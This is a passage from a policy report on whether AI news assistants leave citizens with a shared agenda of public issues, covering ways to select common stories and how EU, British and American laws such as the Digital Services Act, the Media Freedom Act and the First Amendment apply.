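Editors are the obvious choice to pick the shared stories, and in the interviews with recommendation engineers, they played a central role at every organization except news aggregators. But aggregators can use editors too. In 2018, according to Six Colors' *The human curators of Apple News*, about 30 former journalists picked headlines for Apple News, which roughly 90 million people read regularly. 9to5Mac reports that they checked which story many national news sites were leading with, took that as a good proxy for the day's top news, and then picked the report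 with the most context. This was quick and drew on the judgment of many newsrooms, but 9to5Mac also notes that giving the job to a small, unnamed team invites accusations of bias.

News organizations may have little control over who sees their work once another company delivers it. In the newsroom study, an editor at a Chinese commercial outlet said that if the outlet uploads ten videos about a landslide in Nepal, the platform decides who sees which. Publishers whose reporting appears in AI briefings are in much the same position.

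Choosing the shared stories by popularity takes the decision away from any small group, but organized groups can inflate the numbers, and a celebrity's divorce may rank above a pensions bill. A public body could follow published criteria and answer to a parliament, which could also require by law that summaries feature the chosen stories prominently. However, a government that appoints the body's members could use it to keep its own failures out of every briefing. People may also stop trusting the selection, as McCombs thought Taipei voters did with government-controlled television.

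A citizens' panel drawn by lot would be harder to capture, especially if its members changed often. It could decide each month which issues deserve a regular place and leave the daily choice of stories to editors, since it couldn't meet every morning. Small panels are imprecise. If 20% of the public consider an issue the most important, the share on a panel of 100 could easily be from 12% to 28%. The members' concerns also come partly from the news they already follow, so they may repeat the existing agenda unless they hear from people it has left out.

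The same group doesn't have to fill every place. One could go to any story that at least six of ten named newsrooms are leading with, and the other to an issue from the panel's list. A government or company would then have to influence several newsrooms to control the newsrooms' place, although this offers less protection if newsrooms copy one another. If no story meets the threshold that day, the user could choose what fills the place. The company should publish the common stories every day, along with who chose them, so that anyone can object to a choice.

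## Laws and public policies that could protect a common agenda

No European, British or American law requires an AI assistant to give all its users any of the same news. Several laws affect how assistants select news or which publishers they can draw on, but legislators wrote them mainly to protect other things, such as media pluralism, privacy and publishers' income. Some of them could also help keep a common agenda, while others could make people's news less alike.

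### Plurality and a shared agenda

Media law usually aims at plurality, meaning that people can get news from many independent sources. A shared agenda means that many people encounter the same issues, whatever sources they use. A country whose only broadcaster is state-owned may have a shared agenda but no plurality. If ten independent newspapers all report on a vote on rent control, their readers have both. If every citizen's AI assistant uses different outlets and picks different stories, the country has a lot of plurality but hardly any shared agenda.

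Policies that increase plurality can reduce the number of news stories people have in common. If a new law brings more publishers into AI answers and doubles the pool for random eight-item briefings from 200 stories to 400, the average number of items two people share falls from 0.32 to 0.16. But if every briefing reserves two of its eight places for the same two stories, doubling the pool lowers the average only from 2.18 to 2.09. A government can have both plurality and a common agenda, but it probably needs a separate measure for each.

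### Which assistants the Digital Services Act covers

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* regulates online intermediaries and puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to come under these duties (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Google's AI Overviews are already covered because the Commission designated Google Search in 2023.

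The designation is based on ChatGPT's web search, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). OpenAI had itself treated ChatGPT as a search engine in its transparency reports since 2024. But ChatGPT can also answer without searching, and it is unclear how far the duties apply to those answers. Stan (*Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, 2026) reads the designation as covering only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and that the chat function may be one.

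Two researchers at The Future Society argue in *Between Search and Platform* (2026) that products like ChatGPT are hybrids that find information like a search engine but also generate content and interact with users. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have had a drawback, however, because the label comes with a safe harbor from liability, as Stan notes.

The boundary matters for personal news because ChatGPT's memory can influence what it searches for. Scheduled briefings are also hard to classify because the law defines a search engine as a service in which users "input queries". A standing instruction to summarize the news every morning probably counts as a query, but a briefing that the assistant writes without being asked fits the definition less well.

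### A version of the news without profiling

Article 27 of the act requires online platforms to explain in plain language which criteria matter most in their recommendations, and why. Such an explanation could help users of AI briefings, since OpenAI listed the signals behind Pulse without saying how much each one counted. But the article applies only to platforms, so it doesn't cover ChatGPT as a search engine.

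Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines that use recommender systems to offer at least one option without profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to evaluate things like a person's interests. A European Parliament summary also says that the duty applies to both. OpenAI could object that the duty doesn't cover search engines because the act defines a recommender system as one "used by an online platform". But that reading would leave Article 38's mention of search engines with no effect, so a court might well reject it.

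Without profiling, an assistant would have little reason to give two people in the same country different news unless they asked for it, so the option could work as a common briefing if enough people used it. Suppose the common version has the same eight items for everyone, and each personal version draws eight at random from 200 stories. If 10% of users choose the common version, both people have it in only 1% of pairs, and the average number of items two users share rises from 0.32, when everyone has a personal version, to 0.40. If the common version were the default and 90% of users kept it, the average would be about 6.5. The law requires companies to offer the option but not to make it the default.

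In its guidelines, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) tells platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge users toward the one based on profiling. This may lead more users to switch, but switching may have little effect once a feed has changed their habits. In the experiment on X, turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on users' priorities.

Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul the designation of its store, or at least to remove the obligation to offer an option without profiling. The court dismissed the case in November 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025).

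### Risks to civic discourse

At least once a year, and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on the "systemic risks" they create, very large services must assess those risks. They include negative effects on civic discourse, elections, and the freedom and pluralism of the media. Companies must consider the design of their algorithms and their use of data, then take reasonable measures against the risks they find.

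The act does not mention a shared agenda. But the Commission could reasonably ask whether personal summaries leave citizens with few public issues in common, and OpenAI could answer with figures for overlap and fragmentation. One way to reduce the risk would be to reserve places in the summaries for common stories. OpenAI could also conclude that the risk is too small to need a remedy, and the Commission would find that hard to refute until a trial shows that personal summaries divide people's priorities. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the risk assessment to cover a question of plurality, how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility.

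Companies must publish their risk assessments within three months of receiving the report of a yearly independent audit. If the first audit takes a full year from January 2027, OpenAI's assessment may not become public until the spring of 2028.

The crisis power in the EU's Digital Services Act is the closest the act comes to requiring common news. During a serious threat to public security or public health, the European Commission can order very large services that may be contributing to the threat to take countermeasures for up to three months. The act suggests prominently displaying information from public authorities, but the company chooses which measures to take. Wars and epidemics already dominate almost everyone's news, so the power applies when people are most likely to share an agenda anyway.

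### Data for researchers

The act's rules on data access may be its most useful part, because little is known about how much personal summaries have in common. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for data they need to study systemic risks. For ChatGPT, that regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and publish their results free of charge. AlgorithmWatch is already using this procedure to study whether Google's AI Overviews undermine media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine.

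Another rule gives a wider group, including researchers at nonprofit organizations, access to data that anyone can see on a service's interface. This works well for a social network but poorly for an assistant, because almost all of an assistant's answers are private.

Researchers interested in a common agenda could instead ask OpenAI to report, for each country and day, what share of news summaries included each major story and how often two randomly chosen summaries had a story in common. OpenAI could calculate these figures without handing over anyone's conversations. It would have 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would expose trade secrets. It might not have the data if it has never labeled its summaries by event. Researchers would still need surveys to learn about people's priorities.

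### The European Media Freedom Act

The European Media Freedom Act entered into force on May 7, 2024, and was the first EU regulation to address media pluralism, according to Afilipoaie and Ranaivoson in *The European Media Freedom Act*. They note that the Act relies on the reasoning of the EU's internal market because it has no specific legal basis for intervening in cultural matters. The Act mostly regulates the media as an industry. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, gives people a right to "a plurality of editorially independent media content" but no right to news that others also receive.

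Most of the act does not apply to AI assistants. One rule requires very large platforms to give a recognized news outlet their reasons and 24 hours to reply before restricting its content for breaking their terms. The rule does not cover ChatGPT, which is classed as a search engine. Even if it did, it would not work well for assistants, because they can leave an outlet out of their answers without any decision to restrict it.

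From May 2027, the act will also give people the right to change the default settings of devices and menus that control access to programs to suit their interests. This gives users more control but could reduce what they have in common. But the right does not override national rules that give certain media a prominent place.

The act also requires countries to assess how media mergers would affect the formation of public opinion. An AI company that bought a large newspaper could face such an assessment, but it would not face one under this rule if its assistant gained the same influence by attracting users, because there would be no merger.

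### Gradual influence and the AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned manipulative techniques that distort people's behavior and cause significant harm. The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence elections as high-risk. An assistant that gives one issue slightly too much space every morning doesn't fit easily into either category, because its makers may not intend to influence votes and no single briefing does measurable harm.

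Adrian Kuenzler of the University of Hong Kong and Stefan Schmid of the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany see this as a general weakness of EU law. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Study* (2026) summarizes their argument that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act address bias in language models' output only as a by-product of rules on safety and content moderation. They say both laws focus on obvious harm and largely neglect subtle distortions of public debate. They want to combine content moderation with competition policy, rules for the whole chain of companies behind an AI product, and rules for technical design.

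Their criticism applies better to the AI Act than to the Digital Services Act. They published it before the Commission designated ChatGPT, and the Digital Services Act's duty to assess effects on civic discourse is not limited to sudden or obvious ones. Competition policy may also have mixed results. If each assistant has its own lead story, spreading users more evenly across assistants would reduce any one company's influence but make two random users less likely to see the same story.

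### From television menus to AI answers

Germany and Britain already require some companies to make public-interest media easy to find. Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, in force since November 2020, requires the menus of smart televisions and similar devices to make public broadcasters easy to find, along with private channels that regulators consider especially valuable for diversity. Britain's Media Act 2024 requires designated television platforms to give appropriate prominence to the public service broadcasters' apps, such as BBC iPlayer and ITVX.

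Neither set of rules extends easily to AI answers. A television menu lists services for people to choose from, whereas an assistant mixes material from several services into its own text and may name none of them. The German treaty has separate rules for "media intermediaries" such as search engines, which must disclose their main selection criteria and must not discriminate against journalistic content without good reason. Regulators could try to apply these rules to assistants, but they were designed for services that present other people's journalism to the public, and an assistant writes a new text for one person. Even if assistants treated publishers equally, users might not get the same stories.

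The Media Act already requires designated voice assistant services on smart speakers to play a British radio station when a user asks for it. That only helps people who know what they want. A legislature could go further and require an assistant to answer "What's in the news?" with a bulletin from a newsroom. There is some support for extending prominence rules beyond television menus. In 2025 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, called for public service programs to be prominent on YouTube too, by law if necessary.

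Even if these rules were successfully extended, they might do little for a common agenda, because they favor providers rather than stories. An assistant could link every user to the BBC but tell each of them about a different BBC report. To give people issues in common, a rule would have to cover the chosen newsrooms' main stories, much like the reserved places in a briefing. It would also have to set terms for access to their reporting, since the BBC can't be prominent in ChatGPT while the broadcaster blocks OpenAI's crawler.

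### Paying publishers and informing readers

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can set such terms for Google, which it has designated as having "strategic market status". In January 2026 it proposed a separate opt-out from AI Overviews, an option Google said it was exploring, but put off the question of payment. According to Tobitt, the CMA said it would wait 12 months to see how its first measures worked. A rule on payment is therefore unlikely before 2027.

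The News Media Association, which represents British publishers, wants faster action. It has asked the CMA to stop Google from making publishers give its AI products their content for free, and has asked the government to rule out a new copyright exception for text and data mining.

The right to opt out would strengthen publishers' bargaining position. If it led to payment, it could help preserve local reporting that first brings a problem to national attention. In the short run, the BBC could disappear from AI Overviews, as it did from Gemini, but users would probably still hear about the same major events from other outlets.

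IPPR proposed three further measures to the British government in January 2026. The first is collective licensing, in which AI companies would pay many publishers through joint agreements, possibly with help from an independent taskforce. Small and local publishers would gain the most because they are less likely to get deals of their own. Collective licensing would mainly support a plurality of news sources, and it would also improve the supply of reporting.

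The second is a standard "nutrition label" for AI news, which would show users where an answer comes from and how the assistant selected its sources. Users can learn little from a list of sources about whether a story matters to the country. The label could better support a common agenda if it also gave the reason the story was included, for example that most national newsrooms were leading with it. Users who read the label could then distinguish national news from items picked for them.

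IPPR's third proposal is a publicly funded AI news service led by the BBC. Its editors could give every user the same main stories, and the assistant could answer each user's questions about them. This could do more for a common agenda than licensing or labels, but only among the people who use it. If 10% of the public got news from AI each week and a third of them used the BBC's service, it would reach about 3% of the public. If the service heavily personalized its selection of stories, it could divide its users' attention as much as any other assistant.

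### Which problem each measure addresses

| Problem | Measure | Does it cover AI assistants in December 2026? | Possible effect on a common agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can't get news without profiling | Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Not yet for ChatGPT, and its application to briefings is uncertain | Large if most people use the option, otherwise small |
| Companies ignore their effects on public debate | Digital Services Act, risk assessments | Google's AI Overviews; ChatGPT from January 2027 | Could lead companies to include common stories |
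| Outsiders can't see how similar people's news is | Digital Services Act, data access | Google's AI Overviews; ChatGPT from January 2027 | Indirect, by measuring the problem |
| A merger gives one owner too much influence | European Media Freedom Act | Only if an AI company merges with a media company | Small |
| People can't easily find public-interest media | German and British prominence rules | Not AI news summaries | Small unless the rules cover stories as well as providers |
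| Newsrooms lose control and income | CMA measures, collective licensing | The CMA's proposal covers Google; licensing is IPPR's proposal | Helps newsrooms keep discovering shared problems |
| Readers don't know why they got a story | Labels for AI news | IPPR's proposal | Helps readers recognize national issues |
| Assistants have no public-service duty | BBC-led AI news service | IPPR's proposal | Potentially large, but only among its users |

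None of the existing laws directly addresses the possibility that two citizens' news summaries cover none of the same issues. A legislature could require large AI assistants to include a few common stories by default and let users remove them. The constitution would partly determine whether such a law is allowed. Whether it is a good idea depends on who chooses the stories.

### Editorial choice under the American Constitution

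In the United States, such a law would probably violate the First Amendment. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that attacked them. The Court held that editors have the right to choose what to print. It also warned that newspapers might avoid controversial subjects so they wouldn't have to print replies. Similarly, an AI company that had to add common stories to every political briefing might stop offering political news.

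*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large social networks could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform exercises protected editorial judgment when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards, and that a state may not interfere just to produce what it considers a better balance of speech. A law meant to improve the public agenda would have much the same purpose.

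The majority did not decide how the Constitution treats feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do. A briefing built entirely from a user's record resembles such a feed, so its maker might have less constitutional protection than the maker of an assistant that also judges what matters to the country. The law would then be easiest to apply to the assistants that do least for a common agenda. But an assistant writes its own text, which courts may consider closer to a newspaper article than to a feed.

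American law sometimes allows the government to require companies to carry other people's speech. In 1997, in the second *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* case, the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring cable companies to carry local television stations, largely because the requirement did not depend on what the stations broadcast. A law requiring AI summaries to include the day's most important stories would depend on content, so this precedent offers limited support for it. Public funding for a news service or voluntary commitments by AI companies would face fewer constitutional obstacles.

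### When governments choose the news

European governments have more legal freedom to set such rules, and therefore more opportunity to abuse them. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to promote content that reflects "mainstream" values in prominent places such as home pages and trending lists. This can create a common agenda shaped by the state.

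The European Media Freedom Act limits government influence over the media. EU governments may not try to influence the editorial decisions of media companies. They must appoint the heads of public broadcasters through open and transparent procedures, and give these broadcasters adequate and predictable funding. National measures that could affect media pluralism must be justified and proportionate.

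These protections mainly cover media services, which the act defines as services that publish programs or press publications for the general public under someone's editorial responsibility. An assistant that writes a separate briefing for each person may not qualify. If a ministry drew up the list of common stories and sent it to AI companies, the ban on interfering with editorial decisions might not apply. A list based on the lead stories of several independent newsrooms would be safer, because the act protects those newsrooms.
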